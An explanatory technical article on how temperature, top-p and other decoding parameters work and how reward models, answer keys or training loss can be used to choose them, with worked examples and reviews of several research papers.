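# Using reward models to choose decoding parameters for language models

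## Decoding parameters, reward models and the selection procedure

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the decoder, a piece of code around the model, picks one. Decoding parameters are the numbers that control how the decoder picks. The best known is temperature, which sets how strongly the decoder favours likely tokens. Another, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. Changing these parameters doesn't change the model, but it can make the text repetitive or incoherent. A decoding setting, or setting for short, is one full choice of parameter values, such as temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.9.

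People have often chosen decoding parameters by habit. GPT-3.5 had a default temperature of 0.7 and GPT-4 a default of 1.0. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) noted that OpenAI had explained neither number, and they described the general practice as mostly guesswork and trial and error. A reward model can be used to compare settings instead. It is a second network, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, and it scores each response by predicting how well people would like it. The method generates responses under several settings, scores them all and keeps the setting with the highest average score.

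### From raw scores to a sampled token

The last layer of a language model outputs one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Researchers call these raw scores logits. They can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Temperature comes in just before that, as a number *T* that divides every raw score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on where the randomness in AI systems comes from, write the probability of token *i* with raw score $z_i$ as

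$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with raw scores 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Temperature 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Temperature 2 halves the scores, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Temperature changes the ratios between the probabilities but not their order. The first token is 2.7 times as likely as the second at temperature 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and 1.6 times at 2.

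To sample, the decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. In the example at temperature 1, a draw below 0.67 selects the first token, a draw between 0.67 and 0.91 selects the second, and a higher draw selects the third. The decoder appends the selected token to the text, the model computes new scores for the longer text, and the process repeats. Because each token affects the scores for later ones, a single unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the response, so one response is weak evidence about a decoding setting.

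Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, with no random draw. Most software offers this as temperature 0, which programmers handle as a special case because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. According to *sampling params*, a reference page for the popular open-source program vLLM, which runs language models, temperature 0 also switches off top-p and similar rules. Requesting more than one greedy response to a prompt in vLLM produces an error, since a second would in principle repeat the first. In practice, small differences can occur. Together AI, which hosts open models, warns its customers that hardware and other requests running at the same time can shift the raw scores slightly, even with a fixed random seed.

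### The other decoding parameters

Long text sampled from the whole vocabulary drifts into nonsense. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) traced this to the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that each have a tiny probability but together have enough that a long text will include some of them. Truncation rules address this by dropping the tail and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

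Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the three-token example at temperature 1, the first two tokens together reach 0.91, so top-p 0.9 drops the third and rescales the others to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p has an advantage over top-k because the number of tokens it keeps changes with the context, whereas a fixed *k* is too small where hundreds of continuations are plausible and too large where only one or two are.

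Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) recommends a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. With 0.1, the cutoff in the example is 0.067, so the third token, at 0.09, is kept.

All of these rules except top-k interact with temperature, so their results depend on whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, note that Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first by default. In the three-token example at temperature 2, applying temperature first gives probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so top-p 0.9 keeps all three tokens. Truncating first still keeps only two. The effect is much larger with a real vocabulary.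 Roush and colleagues measured a median top-p set of 2 tokens at temperature 1 and about 90,000 at temperature 2. "Temperature 1.5 with top-p 0.9" can therefore mean different things in two programs, and the best setting in one may not be the best in the other. At temperature 1, the order makes no difference, and most truncation rules performed about equally well in the paper's tests.

Penalties act on the raw scores of tokens that have already appeared. The repetition penalty, which Keskar and colleagues introduced in *CTRL* (2019), uses a factor slightly above 1. In the form now common, it divides a positive raw score by the factor and multiplies a negative one by it, so the score falls either way. *CTRL* suggests about 1.2, which would take a score of 2 down to 1.67. The frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every earlier occurrence of the token, and the presence penalty subtracts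 a fixed amount once, however often the token has appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two in one formula. For a token that has already appeared *n* times, it amounts to

$$z' = z - \alpha n - \beta$$

where α is the frequency penalty and β the presence penalty. With α at 0.5 and β at 0, a token with a raw score of 2 that has appeared twice drops to 1.

The length limit is the maximum number of tokens in a response. Generation stops there even if the sentence is incomplete. vLLM's default is 16 tokens, which would cut off nearly any real answer, so anyone comparing settings needs to raise it first.

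Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete one. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends it for translation and summarisation, where the length of a good output is fairly predictable, but not for dialogue or stories. Holtzman and colleagues showed why it is a poor fit for such open-ended text by giving GPT-2 Large a prompt about unicorns in the Andes. Under beam search, the model named a Mexican university and then repeated the name over and over.

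How much decoding parameters matter depends on the task and the model. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, paid readers to mark errors in news paragraphs that GPT-3 had written under various settings. Greedy decoding without a frequency penalty did worst, behind even GPT-2 XL, a model with about a hundredth of the parameters. Greedy decoding with the penalty drew as few error marks as paragraphs by human writers. Renze and Guven, however, found no significant change in accuracy between temperatures 0 and 1 when they tested nine models on multiple-choice exams. The two results are compatible, since the wording of a response can change a lot without changing which answer it selects.

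Both are also old, and training has since removed some of the problem. *LZ Penalty* (2025) proposes a repetition penalty but acknowledges that recent frontier chat models largely do without one, even under greedy decoding. Some closed models also allow almost no choice of settings. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the model, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, requires a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and does not offer top-k. Choosing a setting therefore matters mainly to people who use open-weight models or closed models that still expose the parameters.

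### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is trained on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it and a record of which response a person preferred. The model is normally a language model with a small added layer that maps its internal state at the last token of the response to a single number, the reward score.

To connect scores with preferences, researchers borrow the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as *e* to the power of a score *r* gives

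$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal scores, people should prefer each one 50% of the time. With a gap of 1 point, they should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2 points, about 88%.

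Training adjusts the network so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores the chosen response 1 point below. Most of the correction therefore comes from pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the data, because further passes lead to overfitting.

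The formula uses only differences between scores, so a reward score of 1.4 has no meaning on its own, and scores from two different reward models don't share a scale. Both responses in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the loss doesn't fix the level of one prompt's scores relative to another's. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to a particular prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Average scores for two settings are therefore comparable only if both were used on the same prompts, in which case any such offset cancels out.

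The scores also reflect any patterns in the human choices, including length bias, the tendency to score longer responses higher regardless of quality.

### The selection procedure

With a language model, a reward model and some prompts to hand, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fix the prompts. They should resemble the requests the model will get in use. Put some of them aside as held-out prompts, which play no part in the selection.
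2. List the settings to compare. Keep everything else constant, including the model version, the instructions that precede each prompt and the program that runs the model.
3. Generate several responses to every prompt under every setting. For greedy decoding one is enough.
4. Score each response, together with its prompt, using the same reward model throughout.
5. Average the scores for each setting, first over the responses to a prompt and then over the prompts, so that every prompt counts equally.
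6. Rank the settings by their averages.
7. Generate and score responses to the held-out prompts under the winner and its closest rival, and check that the winner still leads.

The workload is easy to calculate in advance. Testing ten settings on 500 prompts, with four responses per prompt at each setting, means generating and scoring 20,000 responses.

A small example with invented scores shows the arithmetic. It compares three settings, all with top-p 0.9: A at temperature 0.3, B at 0.7 and C at 1.2. Under each setting, the model generates two responses to each of four prompts.

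| Prompt | A (temperature 0.3) | B (temperature 0.7) | C (temperature 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 2.0, 2.2 | 2.1, 1.9 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| Work email | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.3, 0.5 |
| Short poem | −0.6, −0.4 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.5 |
| Bug to fix | 1.4, 1.6 | 1.5, 1.1 | −0.2, −1.0 |
| **Average** | **0.90** | **1.15** | **0.55** |

The ranking by average score is B, A, C. A beats B on the factual question and the bug but loses on the email and the poem, so the two tie on win rate, the share of prompts on which one setting's response beats another's. B has the higher average because its two wins were larger. C has the best poems but finishes last because of its code. Choosing B as the one setting for all prompts means giving up C's poems to get B's reliability elsewhere.

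B leads A by 0.25 points. For a single pair of responses, a gap of that size would mean a preference of about 56% for the higher-scoring response. Suppose that on the held-out prompts B averages 1.02 and A averages 0.95, so B's lead shrinks to 0.07. Shrinkage like this is common because the top-scoring setting usually ranks first partly by luck. With so few prompts, sampling error alone could produce either gap.

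*Writer-R1* (2026), which describes a model trained for open-ended writing, reports a similar case. Its developers varied temperature and top-p and compared the model's scores on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. Temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 scored higher than lower ones. Top-p mattered less, with the best result at 0.8. The developers took these results as support for the setting they had reported, temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.8. They varied each parameter separately, which takes ten runs for five values of each, while testing every combination would take twenty-five. But the effect of top-p depends on the temperature, so the best combination may be one that neither sweep tested.

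### Best-of-N and token-level steering

The reward model is not needed after the selection. The chosen setting applies to every later prompt, and generating a response takes no more compute than before. Two other methods run the reward model while people use the system.

Best-of-N draws N responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score. In the table, C's two poems scored 0.9 and 0.5, so best-of-2 would return the first. This method requires generating and scoring N responses for every request, and someone still has to choose one or more decoding settings for the candidates. In an example from *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), a small Google model generated some candidates at temperature 0.2 and the rest at 0.8 for variety, all with top-p 0.9 and a limit of 160 tokens. A reward model then scored the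 whole pool.

A reward model can also steer the choice of individual tokens. Wang and colleagues class this as guided decoding, their term for methods in which an outside function adjusts the token probabilities during generation. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023), the decoder takes the *k* most probable next tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each of them appended. The decoder then multiplies each reward, a number between 0 and 1, by a strength β and adds the result to that token's raw score before the softmax. If the raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, as in the earlier example, the rewards are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, and β is 2, then the adjusted scores are 2.2, 2.8 and 1.0, and the second token's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.58.

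Deng and Raffel used this method to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, and it did about as well as methods that retrain the model. The overhead depends on the relative size of the two networks. With a small reward model, generation took 3.4 times as much compute for GPT-2 Large but only about 3% more for the much larger LLaMA 65B. The method also needs a reward model that can score unfinished text, which a model trained only on finished responses has not been trained to do. Deng and Raffel therefore trained theirs on comments that people had rated for toxicity, applying the loss at every token so that it would predict the final rating from the beginning of a comment, however short.

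## The case for letting a reward model choose

People who choose settings by reward score usually start by arguing that the obvious alternative, asking human readers, is slow. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web through a text-only browser, and paid contractors to compare pairs of answers. For each pair, a contractor read two paragraph-length answers with their references, considered how well the references supported the claims, and said which answer was more useful. Each comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so comparing two temperatures on 500 questions would take about 83 hours.

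Human comparison takes longer with every setting added. Ten settings form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair on 500 questions would take 3,750 hours at ten minutes per comparison. Comparing nine of the settings with the tenth would take 750 hours, but would rank the nine only indirectly. A reward model scores responses one at a time, so it processes each setting's responses only once, and adding an eleventh setting later requires scoring only the new responses. Ten minutes is a high figure, because these answers were long and came with sources to check. A short chat reply takes a reader less time, though still far longer than it takes a reward model.

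Reward scores are also repeatable. A reward model will give the same response the same score next month, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a developer can compare a new setting with earlier results. Human judgments vary more. When two of the contractors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them called it a tie. But a reward model's errors repeat too. If it overrates long responses, adding more prompts won't average the error away.

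Nakano and colleagues used a combination of human evaluations and reward scores to tune a baseline model, which they had trained purely by imitation on about 6,000 recordings of people browsing and answering questions. They wanted to know how much reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its answers get higher reward scores, would add. At first they saw a gap between the imitation and reinforcement-learning models. Tuning the imitation model's sampling temperature and number of epochs (passes through the training data) was enough to close much of that gap. Afterwards people preferred the largest reinforcement-learning model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time.

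So a poorly chosen temperature can make a training method look worse than it is. The result is weaker evidence about reward scores in particular, because Nakano and colleagues changed the temperature and the number of epochs together without reporting what each contributed, and because people as well as the reward model took part in the choice. They used human evaluations to tune the finished system's temperature, which they set to 0.8. Elsewhere they used such evaluations sparingly, because they found them noisy and expensive, and relied on the reward score for decisions such as when to stop training. They had some grounds for this, because they had checked the score against people's choices on the same task.

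### Training loss as a guide

Training loss takes even less extra compute than a reward score. It measures how much probability a model gives to text that somebody else wrote, and a lower loss means the model predicts that text better. Developers already compute it during training, usually on examples kept out of the training data (the validation loss).

Loss is a poor fit for choosing decoding settings because it doesn't depend on the text the model generates. It can be computed at any temperature, but the temperature with the lowest loss is the one whose probabilities best match the reference text, and people may prefer responses sampled at another temperature. If top-p discards a token that appears in the reference text, that token has zero probability and the loss is infinite. The same happens with greedy decoding wherever the reference text differs from the model's first choice. Ranking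 by loss would therefore put most commonly used settings at the bottom, regardless of the quality of their output.

Even among versions of the same model, the one with the lowest loss often doesn't have the highest reward score. Nakano and colleagues found that the imitation model's reward score usually kept improving after its validation loss had reached its minimum. They used the reward score to decide when to stop training, which meant two, three or five epochs depending on the size of the model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, found something similar with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The version with the lowest validation loss typically didn't have the highest reward score, and the highest-scoring version could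 appear after two to three epochs. Because they also judged the versions with a reward model, their result doesn't show whether loss or reward is closer to what people want.

The training team at Open-Assistant, a volunteer project that built an open chat assistant in 2023, rated sampled replies by hand and concluded that accuracy, the share of tokens in held-out text that a model predicts correctly, was not enough to show whether the model wrote well. The team therefore trained two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and used their scores in place of human ratings. It then calculated how closely the measures agreed in ranking its models. The figures below are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two measures put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

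| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss and accuracy | −0.95 |
| Loss and larger reward model | 0.62 |
| Loss and smaller reward model | 0.26 |
| Accuracy and larger reward model | −0.50 |
| Accuracy and smaller reward model | −0.19 |
| Larger and smaller reward model | 0.88 |

Lower loss is supposed to be better, so if loss were a useful guide, its correlation with reward would be strongly negative. Both correlations were positive, meaning that models with higher loss tended to get higher reward scores. The direction is weak evidence, though. The draft analysis doesn't give the number of models, but a ranking of eight models can produce all six of its values. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only two of the six do: loss agreed with accuracy, and the two reward models agreed with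 each other.

That shows that loss and reward were not interchangeable, but not that the reward models were right, since two networks from the same project may well share errors. The correlations are also about how different models rank, while the question here is how to rank decoding settings for one model.

Open-Assistant wrote a tool for ranking settings, a script in the model/model_eval folder of its code. The script uses a reward model to score sampling reports, the project's name for files of responses generated under several settings. This is close to the selection procedure described above. However, the sample output in the tool's instructions gives beam search, greedy decoding, top-k and a fourth setting exactly the same average score, −1.5927, so it shows how the tool presents its results but offers no evidence about which setting is better. With output like this, it would help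 to read some of the responses and check the individual scores before going further.

### Two temperature curves that disagree

Plotting average reward against temperature is the simplest use of the method, and two papers that did it reached different answers.

Xiong and colleagues tested whether their new training methods kept their advantage at different temperatures. They trained versions of Open-LLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model, to be helpful in conversation, then generated responses to held-out prompts at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. They scored the responses with UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model. UltraRM served as the gold reward model, meaning a second, usually larger, reward model that stands in for human judgement in an experiment. Every model scored considerably higher at 0.7 than at the other three temperatures, except that the model trained with RSO, a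 method that uses a reward model to filter its training responses, scored about as well at 1.0.

The test covered only four temperatures, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.0. UltraRM had also labelled the response pairs used to train most of these models, so the curve shows which temperature scored highest under the same reward model that supplied their training preferences. Xiong and colleagues noted that UltraRM may favour longer responses, but they reported average lengths for each training method and not for each temperature. If responses at 0.7 were longer, length bias could explain some of the peak.

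The two new methods beat both DPO and RSO at all four temperatures, so in this experiment the choice of temperature changed the scores but not which methods came out ahead. This is reassuring for anyone who compares models at a single temperature.

In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards several stated preferences at once, such as vivid imagery and language suited to a beginner, by adjusting the token probabilities during generation. They tested four temperatures, with three responses per question at each, and got a curve that only falls as temperature rises.

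| Temperature | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average surrogate reward | 0.331 | 0.320 | 0.305 | 0.298 |

The total fall is about 10%, which Luo and colleagues called mild. By this measure the best temperature is 0, which Xiong and colleagues didn't test.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the score. MATO doesn't use a trained reward model. It uses what the paper calls a surrogate reward, which it calculates from the language model's own probabilities. For each token $y_i$ the surrogate is

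$$\hat r(y_i) = \beta \log \frac{p(y_i \mid \text{prompt and text so far, with the preference stated})}{p(y_i \mid \text{prompt and text so far})}$$

where β is a scaling constant. Take β as 1. If telling the model to use vivid imagery doubles a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the token earns 0.69. If the instruction halves the probability to 0.1, the token loses 0.69, and if the instruction makes no difference the token earns nothing.

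MATO's decoder raises the probability of the same tokens that earn a high surrogate reward. Lowering the temperature concentrates sampling on the tokens the decoder already makes most likely, so the average surrogate reward should tend to rise as temperature falls, whether or not readers prefer the result. Luo and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that more randomness leads the model to sample more low-reward tokens. The surrogate also has no obvious way to penalise dull or repetitive text. A repeated phrase that is about equally likely with and without the instruction earns roughly zero, while a reward model trained on human choices can score it lower because people tend to reject such responses.

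Luo and colleagues checked the surrogate against two AI judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge scored how well a response met each of its stated preferences, and the surrogate put the preferences in the same order 66 to 72% of the time. This check covers only which preference a given response satisfies best, but choosing a temperature requires knowing which of two responses satisfies the same preference better. Setting a chatbot's temperature to 0 because of this curve would therefore be unwise.

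The goals also differ. Xiong and colleagues measured general helpfulness in models they had trained for it, while Luo and colleagues measured adherence to specific instructions in models whose decoding they had altered. Neither peak can be expected to hold for another model, which supports the basic case for the method. No published curve gives the right temperature for a new model, so it makes sense to have a way to measure it that takes few resources. But the measured temperature will depend on the scorer as well as the model.

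### A temperature for each prompt

Both papers looked for one temperature to use on everything. In the invented example earlier, that meant accepting worse poems in return for reliable code. Dhuliawala, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta avoided this compromise in *Adaptive Decoding via Latent Preference Optimization* (2024) by training a small network to choose a temperature for each prompt. Their paper is the fullest demonstration of using a reward model to choose decoding parameters.

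The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model, and kept its parameters fixed during training, so any improvement had to come from the temperature alone. They added a three-layer network called the AdaptiveDecoder on top of the model. Its input is the model's internal state *h*, the list of numbers from which the model calculates its raw token scores. Its output is a probability for each of six temperatures: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. In use, the decoder picks the temperature with the highest probability and samples with it as usual.

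The module comes in two versions. The sequence-level version runs once, at the last token of the prompt, and sets one temperature for the whole response. The token-level version runs before each new token, so the temperature can change in the middle of a sentence.

Training needs no examples of correct temperatures, which is fortunate because nobody has any. For each prompt the procedure is:

1. Draw 16 temperatures from the module's current probabilities, which start out roughly equal, and generate a response with each.
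2. Score the 16 responses.
3. Take the response with the highest score and the one with the lowest, and note the temperatures that produced them. These are the chosen temperature $\tau^c$ and the rejected temperature $\tau^r$.
4. Adjust the module so that the chosen temperature becomes more probable for that prompt and the rejected one less.

The last step uses this loss, the simplest of several that the paper derives:

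$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log P(\tau^c) - \beta \log P(\tau^r)\big)$$

It has the same form as the loss used to train a reward model, with β log *P*(τ) where the reward score used to be. The constant β controls how strongly the loss reacts to the gap between the two probabilities. With β at 1, the expression simplifies to

$$L = -\log \frac{P(\tau^c)}{P(\tau^c) + P(\tau^r)}$$

Suppose the best response to a prompt came from temperature 0.6 and the worst from 0.2. At the start, both temperatures have a probability of about 1/6, so the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.1, the fraction rises to three quarters and the loss falls to 0.29. If the best and worst responses came from the same temperature, the two terms cancel and, in the sequence-level version, the module learns nothing from the pair.

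Dhuliawala and colleagues found that the module did worse when trained on the chosen temperatures alone, without the rejected ones, because high temperatures were chosen most often whatever the task. This is probably because responses vary more at high temperatures, which therefore often produce both the best and the worst of the 16 responses. For example, if temperature 1.0 produced 30% of the best responses and 40% of the worst, while temperature 0 produced 10% of the best and 5% of the worst, counting only the best responses would favour 1.0, but counting both would favour 0, which was best twice as often as it was worst. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the module got 81.6% of answers right with the full loss and 78.9% when trained only on chosen temperatures, close to the 78.3% achieved with a fixed temperature of 1.0.

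The training set had 4,000 prompts. Half were general requests from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied user prompts, a quarter were GSM8K math problems, and a quarter asked for a 200-word story with a given title. With 16 responses per prompt, the researchers had to generate and score 64,000 responses, about three times as many as in the ten-setting example above. They used a reward model called ArmoRM to score the responses to the general requests and story prompts, and used the known answers to score the math responses.

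After training, the sequence-level module chose low temperatures for mathematics, high ones for stories, and mostly intermediate ones for general prompts, where its choices also varied most. Within the general set, it chose temperature 0 for a question about the capital of Guinea-Bissau and for a request for a translation into Thai, and 1.0 for a request for a campfire ghost story. The module had learned to follow the common rule of using low temperatures for facts and high ones for fiction, although its training included neither that rule nor labels for prompt type.

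### How much the learned temperatures helped

The researchers compared the module's responses with those at each fixed temperature, on prompts it had not trained on. The table gives the module's win rate in per cent, so a figure above 50 means it won more often than it lost. In mathematics, a correct answer beats a wrong one, and if both are correct or both are wrong, each side gets half a win. In the other columns, the response with the higher ArmoRM score wins.

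| Fixed temperature | General prompts | Stories | GSM8K | General prompts, token-level version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.1 | 58.8 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| 0.2 | 53.4 | 57.3 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
| 0.4 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 51.1 | 48.8 |
| 0.6 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 51.4 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 52.8 | 54.6 | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 52.8 |

The sequence-level module beat every fixed temperature on every task, but often by a small margin. The general test set had 1,000 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The module's lead over temperature 1.0 is too large to be explained by chance, but its 50.8% win rate against temperature 0.4 is only half a standard error above 50% and could easily be due to chance.

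The paper doesn't compare the module with a separate preset for each type of prompt, but its table makes this possible. The module would win 50.7, 50.8 and 52.1% of the time against presets of 0 for mathematics, 0.4 for general prompts and 1.0 for stories, or 51.2% on average. Three preset temperatures would therefore capture most of the benefit, as long as something could tell the three types of prompt apart. The module's practical advantage is that it sorts the prompts itself and can vary the temperature among general prompts, although the gain from varying it was small here.

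On mathematics the module reached an accuracy of 81.59%, the same as greedy decoding. It had learned to use the setting that most people would have chosen for arithmetic. Its win rate of 50.7% against temperature 0 would imply a lead of about 1.4 points in accuracy, but the measured accuracies were equal, so differences of this size are best ignored. Fixed temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 scored 79.2% and 78.3%, so the module did avoid the real loss in accuracy from using a high temperature everywhere.

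The main weakness is how the researchers measured the gains on stories and general prompts. They used ArmoRM both to pick the best and worst responses for training and to judge the test responses. The test prompts were new, so the module had not memorised them. But if ArmoRM overrates ornate prose, for example, training would push the module towards temperatures that produce it, and the test would count the result as an improvement. The win rates show that the module learned to raise ArmoRM scores, but not that people would prefer the responses. Human comparisons on the same test prompts would have settled whether they do, and even a second reward model with different training data would have helped. Of the three tasks, only GSM8K has an independent measure of success, and there the module only matched the obvious fixed choice.

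Although the token-level version can do everything the sequence-level version can and more, it did worse on general prompts. It lost narrowly to four of the six fixed temperatures there, and on stories it lost to a fixed temperature of 1.0. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggested that these tasks may not need a temperature that changes within a response, and that one temperature per response is easier to learn from only 4,000 prompts.

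They then designed a task that did need the temperature to change within a response. The model had to write a story in which every sentence began with a word starting with "Ab". A low temperature helps at the start of each sentence, where the model has to obey the rule, and a higher one can make the rest more varied. The token-level module learned this pattern, choosing an average temperature of 0.21 for the first token of a sentence and 0.55 for the others. With the module, the model also followed the rule more reliably than with any fixed temperature, winning 88% of comparisons on this measure against temperature 1.0 and 51% against greedy decoding.

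By ArmoRM score alone, however, the module won only 31.5% of comparisons with temperature 1.0 on the same stories, even though that setting broke the rule most often. The researchers had left the rule out of the prompt they gave ArmoRM, so it scored the texts as ordinary stories. When choosing the training pairs, they had combined ArmoRM's scores with a direct count of rule-following sentences. Without that count, training would have done little to keep the module's temperature low anywhere. A reward score can only reflect requirements in the reward model's prompt, so a developer needs to measure any others, such as a fixed output format, separately.

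The module adds little computation. The sequence-level version runs one small network once per prompt, and the reward model is not needed after training. The module needs the language model's internal state, so it cannot be used with closed models that users can reach only through an online service. Dhuliawala and colleagues expected the same training to work for top-p and top-k, but their experiments covered only temperature. Other researchers have since trained similar decoders on correct answers instead of reward scores. This avoids using the same reward model to train the decoder and judge its choices, but it limits training to tasks with checkable answers.

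## The case for choosing by other measures

On mathematics, the one task with a check independent of the reward model, the AdaptiveDecoder matched greedy decoding but did not beat it. The case against reward scores starts from results like this. If a developer can measure the goal more directly, using a reward model only adds the model's errors.

Suppose a setting's average reward score is its true quality *Q* plus the reward model's average error *e*. The gap between settings A and B is then

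$$(Q_A - Q_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

A reward model's errors cancel out in a comparison of two settings only if they are the same under both. If B is better by 0.05 but A's responses are longer and length bias adds 0.10 to their scores, A comes out ahead by 0.05. Grading with an answer key removes most of the error that varies with the setting. Researchers who train models to reason often prefer answer keys for a similar reason. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Look Inward to Explore Outward* that the field uses fixed grading rules to limit reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting faults in the scorer.

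### Correct answers

The simplest way to use an answer key is to generate answers at every candidate setting, grade them and keep the most accurate setting. This can take a lot of computation. *TempQuant* (Athmaram, Ma and Rao, 2026) tuned one small model on 200 questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and needed about 7,800 graded responses and 170 million generated tokens. Responses averaged about 22,000 tokens, and the heavily compressed model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

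Grading also involves some judgement. The graders in that project took the last answer in the text, so a response that found the right answer and then looped could still count as correct. At temperature 0.3, the compressed model reached the limit on 94% of its GSM8K responses but scored 18%. Counting every unfinished response as wrong would lower the score to about 5%.

A search of this kind finds one setting for a whole task. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoDeco, a system that sets temperature and top-p separately for every token. AutoDeco adds two small networks, called heads, to a language model without changing the model itself. At each step, the first head computes a temperature from the model's internal state, and the second computes a top-p from the same state and the new temperature. The decoder then samples the next token with those two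 values.

The heads learn these values indirectly. The researchers sampled solutions to mathematics problems from several models and kept the correct ones. Training then adjusts the heads so that the decoder gives more probability to each next token in those solutions. This is the same loss that the previous section found unsuitable for choosing settings, but two things make it usable here. The reference text consists of correct solutions, and during training a softer version of top-p replaces the usual cutoff, so no token's probability falls to exactly zero. The soft version multiplies each token's probability by

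$$m_i = e^{-\alpha \max(0,\; c_i - P)}$$

where $c_i$ is the total probability of token *i* and all the tokens more likely than it, *P* is the predicted top-p, and α sets how sharply the multiplier falls. In the three-token example from earlier, with temperature 1, top-p 0.9 and α at 30, the multipliers are 1, 0.74 and 0.05. Ordinary top-p would use 1, 1 and 0. Because the soft multipliers change smoothly with *P*, training can work out which way to move it.

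Two adjustments to training keep the heads from learning extreme temperatures. At many positions the model's most likely token is already correct and the ideal temperature is close to zero, so training skips a large share of these positions, for example 60%. Training also gives less weight to tokens to which the model gave a very low probability, since these would push the temperature too high.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Default sampling means temperature 1 and top-p 1.

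| Model | Greedy | Default sampling | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 44.7 | 43.9 | 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31.8 | 35.6 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 54.2 | 57.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 69.9 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.9 | 60.8 | 62.1 |

AutoDeco beat the better of the two baselines by 0.1 to 2.7 points. On four other benchmarks, covering science and general knowledge questions, code and instruction-following, the average gain was 0.3 to 1.6 points, even though the heads had trained only on mathematics. Generation took 1 to 2% longer.

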